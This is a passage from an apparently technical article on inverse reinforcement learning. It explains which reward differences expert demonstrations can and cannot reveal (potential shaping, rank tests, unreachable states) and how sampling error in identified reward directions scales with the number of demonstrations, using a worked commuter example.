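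Kalouptsidi and colleagues also re-examined an earlier model of American farmers' decisions about whether to plant crops, which set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. Using data on land prices, they estimated those costs and rejected the original assumption. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, because that response is identified. An analyst who checked only that prediction would have had no reason to doubt the model's other predictions. But the two versions predict opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

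### The reward itself, and behaviour in a changed environment

A planner who wants to know how much the commuter would value a park somewhere else needs θ₂, but cannot infer it from her trips. In general, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to its values in situations the expert never reaches.

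As long as the environment stays fixed, it does not matter which reward in an equivalence class an algorithm returns. Few people want a reward for its own sake. They want good behaviour, and all the rewards in the class produce the same behaviour by definition.

Now suppose the city rebuilds the roads so that their destinations swap, and the right road leads to the park. A navigation app chooses the commuter's road for her, using weights learned from her earlier trips. Going left is worth θ₁ and going right is worth θ₂, so

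log [π(left) / π(right)] = θ₁ − θ₂

With the true weights, (2, 0), the log-odds of going left are still 2, so a soft-optimal app would go left 88.1% of the time. With the estimate (1, 1), the two roads get equal estimated rewards and the app goes left 50% of the time. She gains 2 from the left road and nothing from the right, so her expected reward falls from 1.76 to 1.00. With (0, 2), it would fall to 0.24. On the original roads, all three pairs of weights give 1.76.

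More trips on the original roads would not reduce this loss. The smallest-norm estimate always makes the two weights equal, so the app splits its choices evenly whether it has learned from 20 trips or 10,000, and its error in the new environment has no variance.

Using log π as the reward doesn't solve this either, because it attributes her whole preference to the road, as if the weights were (2, 0). Those weights happen to be right for this commuter, but for someone who cares only about the park, they would give the wrong route on 88.1% of mornings after the swap. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that comparisons under different transition probabilities generally need further assumptions.

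The harm from the ambiguity depends on how much the environment changes. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one environment identify the reward only within a subspace specific to that environment, and the reward transfers only where the new environment's subspace overlaps enough with it. The full swap is the worst case here, because the value of θ₁ + θ₂ places no constraint on θ₁ − θ₂. Suppose instead that the destinations swap at random on one morning in ten, after she has chosen a road. The log-odds are then θ₁ + 0.8θ₂. The estimate (1, 1) gives 85.8% left turns instead of 88.1%, which lowers her expected reward by only about 0.05. This would still fail Skalse and colleagues' condition, since the two answers differ, but many users could accept that loss.

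The size of the reward error does not reliably predict the loss. The weights (50, −48) also fit the original trips perfectly, and their squared error is 4,608. Yet with these weights, the app would go left practically every time after the swap, for an expected reward of 2.00. Recovering the reward is sufficient for good behaviour in a new environment, but not always necessary.

Better estimation can reduce part of the error in transfer. Hao and colleagues trace that error to two sources, the transitions in the new environment and the reward learned in the old one. They show that estimating the reward and planning with it jointly, instead of one after the other, makes the result less sensitive to certain errors from the old environment. With unlimited data, however, the two procedures give the same answer, and that answer depends on the normalisation (the rule that picks one reward from the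 equivalence class). If the rule picks (1, 1), the commuter goes left half the time under both procedures.

The table compares the four targets for the commuter. Its last column gives the error of (1, 1), the smallest-norm estimate from unlimited trips on the original roads.

| Target | Depends on | Types of error | Error of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her policy on the original roads | θ₁ + θ₂ | Estimation variance, approximation error | 0 |
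| Differences in value between policies on the original roads | θ₁ + θ₂ | Estimation variance, approximation error | 0 |
| The reward itself | θ₁ and θ₂ separately | Estimation variance, approximation error, reward ambiguity | Squared error of 2 |
| Good behaviour after the swap | θ₁ − θ₂ | Estimation variance, approximation error, reward ambiguity | Loss of 0.76 in expected reward per trip |

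## Compute which reward differences one environment cannot reveal

Two of the four targets depend only on θ₁ + θ₂, which the commuter's trips reveal. In a larger problem, with dozens of features and thousands of states, nobody can see at a glance which combinations of weights the expert's behaviour reveals. But an analyst can compute them before collecting any demonstrations, using the features, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a list of the states the expert can reach.

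### All the rewards behind one policy

Start with the largest class, in which the reward may be any function of state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal expert follows the policy π exactly when the reward has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′)

where f is any function that gives each state a number.

Only rewards of this form produce π. The logarithm of the softmax formula above relates r to λ log π and V, and solving for r gives this form with f = V.

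Conversely, for any f, the formula defines a reward r whose softmax policy is π. To show this, we guess that the expert's long-run values are Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + f(s). Then V(s) = f(s) + λ log Σ_b π(b | s), which equals f(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. Adding γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′) to r(s, a) gives back λ log π(a | s) + f(s), so the guess satisfies the definition of Q. Kang shows that only one Q can satisfy it, because applying the right-hand side of the definition to two candidates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, so two solutions cannot differ. The guess is therefore correct, and its softmax is π because f(s) adds the same amount to every action's value in a state.

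In both directions, f is the expert's long-run value V, so the policy does not constrain how much the expert values each state. With f = 0, the reward is λ log π and every state has the same long-run value, so the expert has no reason to look ahead. Any soft-optimal behaviour, however far-sighted, is therefore consistent with an expert who cares only about the present step.

Two rewards in this family differ by f(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′), where f is now the difference between their value functions. This difference is called potential shaping. Its expected discounted sum is f at the starting state, whatever actions the agent takes, so it affects no choice. In the simplest case, f is constant. For example, at γ = 0.9, setting f to 10 everywhere adds 1 to every reward.

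The formula also shows how many reward values stay free. With n states and k actions, there are nk reward values. In each state the policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities, because the last one follows from the others, so nk − n(k − 1) = n values remain free. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 reward values, of which the policy determines 300 and leaves 100 free. The free share is always one in k, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

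The exact kind of noise in the expert's choices matters little. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows the same ambiguity for an expert who chooses actions by a softmax over the optimal action values. The ambiguity grows if the reward can also depend on the next state, because changes that preserve each action's average reward over next states don't affect the expert's choices. Suppose the left road ended at the park on a random half of mornings and at a building site on the rest. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching the park and subtracting 1 from the reward for reaching the building site would not affect the commuter's choice.

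### What the reward class rules out

Most reward classes are much smaller than this, and only the shaping changes that stay inside the class cause ambiguity. A single assumption can rule out nearly all of them. Suppose a task ends after T steps and its reward may differ from step to step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) expresses all the compatible rewards as the solutions of one system of linear equations. The value after the last step is zero, but each earlier step has its own f, so nT reward values stay free. With 100 states, 4 actions and ten steps, 1,000 of the 4,000 reward values are free.

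If the reward is the same at every step before a fixed deadline, Cao and colleagues prove that the expert's policy can determine it up to an added constant. There must be some number of steps after which the expert could be in any state, and different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. The deadline makes this possible because the expert's last choice reflects only immediate reward, so comparing it with earlier choices isolates the value of the future. In their example, the expert can move from A to B or C, from B to A, and from C to B, and a horizon of seven steps is enough. The observer must know the policy separately for each step, and the result depends on the assumption that the reward stays the same throughout.

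For linear classes, the unidentified directions are those in which the loss is flat. They form the kernel of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, so an analyst can compute them by finding the directions that this matrix maps to zero. The kernel is the same for every θ (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Corollary B.3).

The reason lies in a formula for the Hessian:

H(θ) = (1/λ) Σ_t E[A_t A_tᵀ]

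For each feature, A_t lists the amount the expert can expect to collect after its action at step t, minus the amount it could expect before choosing that action. A direction has zero curvature only if the corresponding weighted sum of these entries is zero after every action the expert might take. Potential shaping meets this condition under any policy, because the total shaping reward still to come from state s is f(s) whatever the expert does. For every θ, a soft-optimal expert can reach the same states and has some chance of taking each action in them. The kernel is therefore the same for every θ, so an analyst can compute it without demonstrations by setting θ = 0, which describes an imaginary expert with no preferences.

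For the commuter, all four entries of the Hessian equal p(1 − p), where p is her probability of going left. This value is 0.105 at her true weights and 0.25 at (0, 0). In both cases, multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives the zero vector.

### A rank test

The corollary applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. With discounting, the formula from Cao and colleagues leads to the same test. The test uses the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

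1. List the states the expert can reach. A soft-optimal expert sometimes takes every action, so a state is reachable if any sequence of actions could lead there from a possible starting state.
2. Write the feature matrix Φ, with one row for each action in each reachable state and one column for each feature.
3. Write the shaping matrix B, with the same rows and one column for each reachable state. In each row, put 1 in the column of the current state, then subtract γ times the probability of moving to each state.
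4. Place the two matrices side by side and compute m = rank [Φ B] − rank B. This is the number of independent directions that behaviour reveals.
5. With d features, d − m independent directions are unidentified. To find them, solve Φξ = Bf. Each solution ξ is a change to the weights that has the same effect as shaping by f.

In a task with a fixed number of steps, the same place at two different steps counts as two states. The end of the task needs no column because its value is zero.

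The commuter's environment has three states: home, the park and the end of the right road. She has two actions at home, and her only action at either destination is to arrive. The columns θ₁ and θ₂ below form Φ, and the other columns form B.

| State and action | θ₁ | θ₂ | Home | Park | End of right road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, go left | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Home, go right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
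| Park, arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| End of right road, arrive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three columns of B are linearly independent, so B has rank 3. The full table has rank 4, so m = 1. With two features, this leaves one direction unidentified.

We can find it by solving the rows from the bottom up. The last row makes f zero at the end of the right road, and the second row then makes f zero at home. The third row gives ξ₂ = f(park), and the first gives ξ₁ = −f(park), so setting f(park) to −1 yields (1, −1). Moving one unit of liking from the park to the road is therefore potential shaping, with a potential of −1 at the park. If all four rewards could vary freely, three of the four dimensions would be ambiguous. The class fixes both rewards on the right-hand route at zero, which leaves only this one.

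The test can mislead if the transition probabilities are estimates. Rolland, Viano and colleagues warn in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that small errors easily change the rank of a matrix. Suppose both roads led to the park on half of all mornings and the class contained only θ₂. Her choice would not affect her chance of seeing the park, so m should be 0. If the observer's estimates of the two probabilities are 0.52 and 0.49, her log-odds seem to be 0.03θ₂ and the test returns 1. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds would then become an error of 3.3 in θ₂. It is safer to remove from each feature whatever shaping can reproduce and treat the remainder as zero if it is no larger than the errors in the transition probabilities.

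In environments with too many states to list, an analyst can estimate the Hessian from simulated runs and look for directions in which it is close to zero.

### A new feature adds variance or ambiguity, never both

Adding a column to a matrix either raises the rank by one or leaves the rank unchanged. A new feature therefore raises either m, the number of directions behaviour reveals, or d − m, the number it does not reveal. This assumes the new feature is not a weighted sum of the others. If it is, as when the braking analyst entered speed in two units, the extra weight is redundant and the reward is no more ambiguous than before.

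If m rises, the expert's policy depends on one more number that must be estimated from the demonstrations, so estimation variance grows. The existing unidentified directions stay the same and do not involve the new weight. If m does not rise, the new feature equals a weighted sum of the old ones plus potential shaping. The class can then produce exactly the same policies as before, so the feature cannot improve the best possible fit to any set of demonstrations.

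The table applies the rule to the commuter who works shifts. As before, θ₃ is an extra liking for the left road at night, and the new weight θ₄ is an extra liking for the park at night.

| Weights in the class | d | m | Unidentified directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| θ₁, θ₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| θ₁, θ₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, θ₄ | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A feature that adds ambiguity can also make previously identified weights unidentifiable, as adding θ₂ does to θ₁. Whether the data can identify a weight therefore depends on the other features in the class.

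The size of a class is therefore also a poor guide to its ambiguity. In the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a class can have as many as 300 features and no unidentified direction, and features drawn at random would almost certainly achieve this. Beyond 300, each further independent feature must add an unidentified direction. Yet a class with a single feature can be entirely ambiguous. For example, if a courier's runs always end at the depot, the feature could be the number of metres each step brings the courier closer to it. Without discounting, the feature's total over a run is the starting distance from the depot, whichever route the courier takes. The feature is potential shaping with f equal to the distance to the depot, so its weight cannot be inferred from any number of runs.

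Features that people choose by hand are riskier than random ones. Likely examples are measures of progress towards a goal and pairs such as a road and the place it leads to. For a neural network, the rule holds only near a given parameter setting, where the derivative of the reward with respect to each parameter acts as a feature. The counts may differ at another setting.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

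A common way to shrink the class is to assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Two such rewards with the same policy still differ by f(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′). This difference cannot depend on the action, so in each state the average of f over next states must be the same for every action. If only a constant f meets this requirement, behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant.

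Rolland and colleagues express this as a rank condition. They take one action's transition matrix, subtract each other action's matrix from it separately, and stack the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states and 4 actions, it has 300 rows and 100 columns and needs rank 99.

The condition is easier to picture when actions have deterministic outcomes. Two states are linked if the expert can reach each of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues prove that if a state-only reward can explain the expert's behaviour in such an environment, the behaviour determines that reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states.

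Random outcomes make the requirement stricter, because two actions can have different effects and still give f the same average. Suppose one action leads to state A or C with equal probability and another always leads to B. If f is 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C, its average is 1 under both actions, so choices between them reveal nothing about this f. The problem disappears if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states.

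The condition also fails whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the expert's actions. If f depends only on the weather, its average tomorrow is the same whatever the expert does today. The commuter's behaviour therefore cannot show how much she enjoys sunshine for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains with any number of experts, even if weather patterns differ between their environments.

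The result of the state-only assumption can depend on how the analyst defines the states. With the three states above, a state-only reward cannot express a liking for the road. If the end of the right road is worth 0, log-odds of 2 mean that the park is worth 2. This answer is unique, but it amounts to (0, 2) when the truth is (2, 0). Suppose instead that the analyst treats each road as a state. A state-only reward can now express her liking for the left road, so the class includes the truth. The two roads are linked because she can reach either from home. But the park and the end of the right road are not linked, because each is reached by its own road, so (1, −1) is again unidentified.

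In larger problems, behaviour can contradict the assumption that reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists only if a certain system of equations has a solution. With 100 states and 4 actions, the system has 300 nontrivial equations in 100 unknowns, so it would have no solution for most policies. The commuter has only one real choice, so her system has one nontrivial equation, which always has a solution.

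Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn the reward separately from the shaping. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learned policy, using the score g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), and treats g as the reward. Kang proves that g equals a true state-only reward, up to a constant, if outcomes are certain, chains of links connect all the states and training converges exactly. Kang also shows what goes wrong when each condition fails. For instance, if g may also depend on the action, every shaped version of the reward fits equally well.

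### States the expert never reaches

Potential shaping ties the rewards in different states together, but the reward in a state that the expert can never reach is completely free. If 10 of the 100 states are out of reach, their 40 reward values add 40 degrees of freedom to the 90 that shaping leaves in the other 360 values, for a total of 130 out of 400.

A state missing from the demonstrations may be unreachable or only rare. A state that comes up in one run in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 runs. More demonstrations will eventually show what the expert does in a rare state, so the uncertainty there is estimation variance, but they will never show what the expert does in an unreachable one. The transition probabilities and starting states determine whether a state is reachable, so the rank test begins with them.

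A linear class can fill some of these gaps. If tolls occur on roads that the expert uses, the estimated weight for tolls also applies to a toll road that the expert cannot reach. This assumes that tolls matter equally everywhere. If a feature occurs only in unreachable states, its column in Φ is all zeros, so the test classifies its weight as unidentified.

This ambiguity matters if the learned reward will guide someone who starts somewhere the expert did not, or if a closed road opens. It does not affect predictions for the same expert starting from the same places. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* points out that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one mostly reflects the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

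### A strictly optimal expert

The difference between estimation variance and ambiguity is clearest when the expert always takes the single best action. This expert repeats the same action every time it visits a state, so one visit to each state reveals the whole policy. No estimation variance remains, but the reward is more ambiguous than it would be with a soft-optimal expert.

The rewards that make this policy the only optimal one are

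r(s, a) = f(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′) − g(s, a)

where g is zero for the action that the expert takes and positive for every other action. As before, f is the expert's long-run value and may be any function. The new term g is the loss from taking a worse action. A soft-optimal expert's mistakes reveal the size of that loss, but a strictly optimal expert reveals only that it is positive. With 100 states and 4 actions, f contributes 100 free numbers and g contributes 300 more that may take any positive value.

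These rewards form a cone, meaning that any positive multiple of one also fits. For the commuter, the cone is the half-plane of weights with a positive sum. We can determine this half-plane from her first morning, and observing the next 9,999 does not narrow it.

A strictly optimal expert may also leave many reachable states unvisited. Rewards there are almost unconstrained, as long as they are too low to make a detour worthwhile. The commuter never takes the right road, so its destination could be slightly unpleasant or unbearable, but not so attractive that the right road would be better than the left.

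If an observer wrongly treats such an expert as soft-optimal, raising θ₁ + θ₂ always improves the fit to a record of only left turns, however long, so the estimate is infinite. Penalising large weights makes the estimate finite, but its value then depends largely on the size of the penalty. The observer may not be able to tell from a short record which model is right, because the soft-optimal commuter, who goes left 88.1% of the time, has about an 8% chance of making 20 left turns in a row. The chance of making 50 in a row is only about 0.2%.

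## Estimate the sampling error in the part the data can reveal

The rank test divides the space of a soft-optimal expert's d weights into m directions that behaviour reveals and d − m that it does not. In the revealed directions, error comes from the finite record, and standard statistical theory gives its size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work this out for linear reward classes in tasks with a fixed number of steps, starting with the case m = d, where behaviour reveals every direction.

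### From noisy averages to noisy weights

Adding up the features over the steps of a demonstration gives its feature total. For the commuter with only θ₁ in the class, the total is 1 if she goes left and 0 if she goes right. The loss that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study, which underlies both maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and some adversarial methods, is

L(θ) = J(θ) − θ·φ̂

J(θ) is the value of the soft-optimal policy for the weights θ, including its bonus for varied choices, and φ̂ is the average feature total in the record. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the learned policy's average feature total equals φ̂ there. For the commuter, this means choosing θ₁ so that the learned policy goes left as often as she did.

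The demonstrations enter this loss only through φ̂, so all of the sampling error in the weights starts as sampling error in an average. Let φ_E be the average after unlimited demonstrations and θ* the weights that minimise the loss there. Near θ*, changing the weights by a small amount Δ changes the model's average feature total by HΔ, where H is the Hessian at θ*. Solving for the weights gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹(φ̂ − φ_E)

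If G is the covariance of the feature total from one demonstration to the next, the average over n independent demonstrations has covariance G/n. It is also close to normal when n is large, so

√n (θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, H⁻¹GH⁻¹)

For the commuter with only θ₁, G and H both equal p(1 − p) = 0.105, so the variance of the estimate is 0.105/(0.105²n) = 9.52/n, as before.

With several weights it helps to have a single measure of error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the squared error in the Hessian norm, ‖x‖²_H = xᵀHx, which weights an error in each direction by the curvature of the loss there. Its expected value is

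E‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_H ≈ d*/n, where d* = tr(GH⁻¹)

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The expected excess loss is half as large, d*/2n.

All of this holds even if the true reward is outside the class. The estimate then converges to θ*, the best fit within the class. For the commuter who likes the left road less after dark, the estimate from a class with only θ₁ converges to 1.42, although her daytime weight is 2. The gap is approximation error, which d*/n does not include.

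### The effective dimension

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call d* the effective dimension. It has a simple value when the reward class contains the expert's reward and nothing in the environment is random, including the starting state. Feature totals then differ between demonstrations only because the expert chose differently. Their covariance G is the sum over steps of E[A_t A_tᵀ], where A_t is, as before, the change in expected feature totals due to the action at step t. The Hessian is the same sum divided by the temperature λ. So G = λH, and

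d* = tr(λHH⁻¹) = λd

They write β for the temperature, so their formula is d* = βd. At a temperature of 1, each extra weight that behaviour reveals therefore adds 1/n to the squared error in the Hessian norm and 0.5/n to the excess loss. This is why adding θ₃ raised the commuter's excess loss from 0.5/n to 1/n.

Random transitions can make d* much larger. Suppose the left road leads to the park on 60% of mornings and the right road on 50%, θ₂ is the only weight in the class, and the commuter is indifferent to parks, so θ₂ = 0. Her log-odds of going left are 0.1θ₂ = 0, so she goes left half the time. The Hessian is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. The feature total is now whether she reaches the park, which depends mostly on luck and has a variance of 0.2475. The effective dimension is therefore 0.2475/0.0025 = 99, even though the class has only one weight.

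Maximum likelihood avoids this extra variance because it scores only the roads she chose, not where they happened to lead. Its variance for θ₂ is 400/n, compared with 39,600/n for the method that matches feature totals. With 10,000 trips, the variances are 0.04 and 3.96. The two methods are equivalent when transitions are deterministic.

With random transitions, the likelihood loss may not be convex, so an algorithm that moves downhill may not find the best weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step example in which two sets of weights have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, while the weights halfway between them have a loss of 1.64. It is still unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute in such environments. But both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so a large d* is a reason to collect more demonstrations or change the method, not a sign of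 reward ambiguity.

### Guarantees for a finite record

The formulas so far are approximations for large n. Theorem 4.4 gives a version for finite n. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_H ≤ d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(μn²)

B is the largest possible length of a feature total, and μ, the smallest eigenvalue of H, is the curvature in the flattest direction. The second term quickly becomes negligible as n grows. The theorem applies only once n exceeds a threshold that, with everything else fixed, is proportional to 1/μ. Below that threshold, the estimate could land where the curvature is quite different from that at θ*.

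For the commuter with θ₁ alone and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give a threshold of about 2,800 trips. At 10,000 trips, they guarantee a squared error in θ₁ below 0.036, while the normal approximation gives a 95% limit of 0.0037. The theorem is therefore a conservative guide to the number of trips needed, but it is useful because it establishes that the excess loss falls as 1/n. Earlier analyses had shown only a rate of 1/√n, at which halving the excess loss would take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

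No estimator can improve on this d/n rate, even if the weights are already known approximately. By Theorem 4.5, for any estimator and any small region of possible weights, once n is large enough, the region contains some true weights for which the squared error in the Hessian norm is at least cλd/n with probability at least one half. The proof uses at least 8^d candidate sets of weights that are too close together for n demonstrations to distinguish reliably, but far enough apart that confusing two of them produces an error of this size. The constant c is only about 0.00014, so the theorem gives only a weak lower bound on the error for a given n.

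The upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, when the class contains the expert's reward and the environment is deterministic. With random transitions, the upper bound contains the larger d*, and the two bounds can differ.

### An error measure that ignores flat directions

These results might seem to show that the learned reward converges to the true one. Whether it does depends on the Hessian norm.

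In the commuter's class with θ₁ and θ₂, all four entries of H are 0.105, so for an error of x₁ in the first weight and x₂ in the second,

‖x‖²_H = 0.105(x₁ + x₂)²

The Hessian norm gives no weight to an unidentified direction. If the truth is (2, 0) and the estimate is (1, 1), the errors are −1 and 1, which sum to zero, so the error in the Hessian norm is zero. It is also zero for the estimate (50, −48), whose ordinary squared error is 4,608.

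Near θ*, the squared error in the Hessian norm is about 2λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the behaviour under θ* and the behaviour under the estimate, so it measures misprediction even though it is written in terms of weights. Proving that this error goes to zero shows that the learned behaviour converges, but the weights could still be anywhere along a flat direction.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.4 assumes that H has positive curvature in every direction, which rules out reward ambiguity. They show that the analysis still works without this assumption if the weights are projected onto the directions that behaviour reveals. The effective dimension then counts only those directions, so in the simple case it is λm instead of λd, and μ becomes the smallest positive eigenvalue. For the commuter, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both project to (1, 1), so the modified theorem guarantees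 convergence to (1, 1) whichever pair is true.

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter is locally identifiable (no other value nearby gives the same distribution of data) exactly when this matrix is nonsingular (it maps no direction to zero). For a soft-optimal expert, the Hessian is λ times the Fisher information of a demonstration, so a demonstration carries no information along a flat direction of the loss.

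One regularity condition matters for complicated reward classes. The information matrix must have the same rank throughout some neighbourhood of the parameter, as the notes *Rothenberg (1971)* explain. Suppose the commuter's log-odds were θ³ for a single parameter θ. Every θ would give a different probability of going left, so θ would be identifiable. But the slope of θ³ is zero at θ = 0, so the information there is also zero. Linear reward classes avoid this problem because their flat directions are the same at every θ, but a neural network may not.

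Dufour and Hsiao state that no estimator of an unidentified parameter can be consistent, meaning certain to approach the true value as the sample grows. The commuter's trips cannot distinguish (2, 0) from (0, 2), and the squared distance between these pairs is 8. For any estimator and any number of trips, the squared error averaged over the two cases is at least a quarter of that, or 2. The smallest-norm estimate reaches this minimum with unlimited trips, and no algorithm can lower the worse of the two errors below 2.

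*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds an ellipsoidal confidence region that is wide in directions where the accumulated information is small. Along a flat direction, the region is unbounded. After 10,000 trips, a 95% region for the commuter is a band in which θ₁ + θ₂ lies between about 1.94 and 2.06, while θ₁ itself can take any value. More trips narrow the band but still leave θ₁ unrestricted.

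Software can hide this. A program that returns the smallest-norm estimate and computes its standard error from repeated samples would report θ₁ as 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.03, even though the true value is 2. The interval measures only how much the estimate varies between samples.

### Rates for a chosen representative

Another way to prove convergence is to specify in advance which compatible reward the method should find. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do this without assuming a linear reward. Their data are one long run of N steps by a soft-optimal expert on a discounted task.

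Their method has two stages. The first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, which favours policies that make the recorded actions probable and, optionally, penalises complicated ones. The second takes λ log π̂, the temperature times the logarithm of the estimated policy, as a provisional reward and adds the potential shaping that minimises the average squared reward. This average weights states and actions by how often the expert visits them. Only one reward achieves the minimum, and Belomestny and colleagues call it the least-squares reward.

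For the commuter's two-step trips, with no discounting, this rule gives 0.119 for both the left road and the park, and −0.881 for both the right road and its destination. The left road is worth 1 more than the right road, and the park 1 more than the other destination. The rule therefore splits her preference equally between road and destination, as the weights (1, 1) do, and would do so for any true weights that sum to 2.

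The main result bounds the average squared distance between the estimated reward and the least-squares reward. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, it is at most

λ²(log(1/α) + 2)[Δ + Kτ/N]

Δ is the approximation error of the policy class, including any penalty. K measures the size of the class and includes some logarithmic factors. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the current state is nearly independent of the starting state, so N/τ acts as the number of independent observations. α is the smallest probability that the class allows for any action, and it appears because the logarithm of a very small probability is hard to estimate. The second stage does not amplify errors from the first, because removing the best-fitting shaping term is a projection, which cannot make an error larger.

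The expression in brackets is a bias-variance trade-off, with Δ acting as the bias and Kτ/N as the variance. But both terms measure distance from the least-squares reward, so the bound does not include the distance from that reward to the expert's true reward.

Convergence can be slow when the policy class is flexible. If the state has q dimensions and the long-run values are smooth to order s (roughly, they have s derivatives), the squared error falls as N^(−2s/(q+2s)), apart from logarithmic factors. When s = 2, halving the squared error takes four times as many steps in four dimensions and sixteen times as many in twelve. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better exponent, but their proof fixes the shaping function in advance, so the estimator only has to learn the policy. Their lower bound therefore describes estimation variance. If the shaping function could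 also vary, the argument with (2, 0) and (0, 2) would apply and the bound would not fall to zero.

All of this assumes the learner can compute the second stage exactly, which requires the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run visit frequencies. When these are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the transitions with a finite set of functions and fit the shaping term step by step on a second, independent record. They also prove a bound for this version, with extra terms for each approximation. One term contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9, so the bound is little help in deciding how much data to collect.

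According to the introduction, the least-squares step selects "a canonical representative" of the compatible rewards but does not remove the equivalence between them. The abstract describes the method less carefully, as resolving the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. The rates measure how quickly the method finds the selected reward, not whether that reward is a good choice.

### Rare situations and weak influence

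Estimation variance can also be large enough to look like ambiguity. Suppose that only 1% of the commuter's trips are at night, instead of half. The estimate of θ₃, her extra liking for the left road at night, is still the log-odds at night minus the log-odds by day. Its variance is

9.52/(0.01n) + 9.52/(0.99n) ≈ 962/n

With 1,000 trips, the variance is 0.96. This is a large error for a weight whose true value is zero, and the estimate may still not be usable even with ten times as many trips as the earlier 100. With 100,000 trips, the variance falls to 0.0096. The error from adding θ₂ stays at 2 regardless of the number of trips.

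The figure of 0.96 is optimistic. A record of 1,000 trips contains about ten at night, and there is a 28% chance that she goes left on all ten, which would make the estimate of θ₃ infinite. The threshold in Theorem 4.4 excludes this kind of failure.

The next table shows how the variance depends on the share of night trips. The last two columns give the number of trips needed for a standard error of 0.1 and the number of night trips among them.

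| Share of trips at night | Smallest eigenvalue of H | Variance of θ₃ | Trips needed | Night trips among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 38.1/n | 3,810 | 1,905 |
| 10% | 0.0093 | 106/n | 10,600 | 1,060 |
| 1% | 0.0010 | 962/n | 96,200 | 962 |
| 0.1% | 0.00010 | 9,534/n | 953,000 | 953 |
| None | 0 | Not identified | No number is enough | – |

When night trips are rare, the observer needs about 950 of them, however many day trips are also recorded, so the useful sample size for θ₃ is the number of night trips. An observer who can choose which trips to record should record equal numbers by day and by night, and then needs only 3,810 trips in total.

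The table assumes that the learner models day and night trips separately, given how many of each are in the record. If the learner instead matched feature totals and assumed that exactly 1% of trips are at night, the variance would rise from 962/n to about 8,070/n. For example, if a record of 1,000 trips happened to contain 12 at night instead of 10, the learner would treat the extra left turns at night as evidence that she likes the left road more after dark.

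Measuring error in the Hessian norm also hides how imprecise the estimates are for rare situations. The expected squared error in that norm is 2/n for every row of the table except the last, because the curvature falls as fast as the variance rises. With 1,000 trips, 1% of them at night, the error in the Hessian norm is 0.002, while the ordinary squared error of θ₃ is 0.96. The excess loss is also the same for each of these rows, since a poor estimate of θ₃ worsens predictions for very few trips.

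The general rule follows from the normal approximation. In the deterministic case, with the expert's reward in the class, the covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹ simplifies to λH⁻¹. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ, the variance of the estimate is therefore λ/(μn), and a standard error of ε requires

n = λ/(με²)

demonstrations. Halving the curvature doubles the number needed. As μ approaches zero, this number grows without limit, but it is finite for every positive μ.

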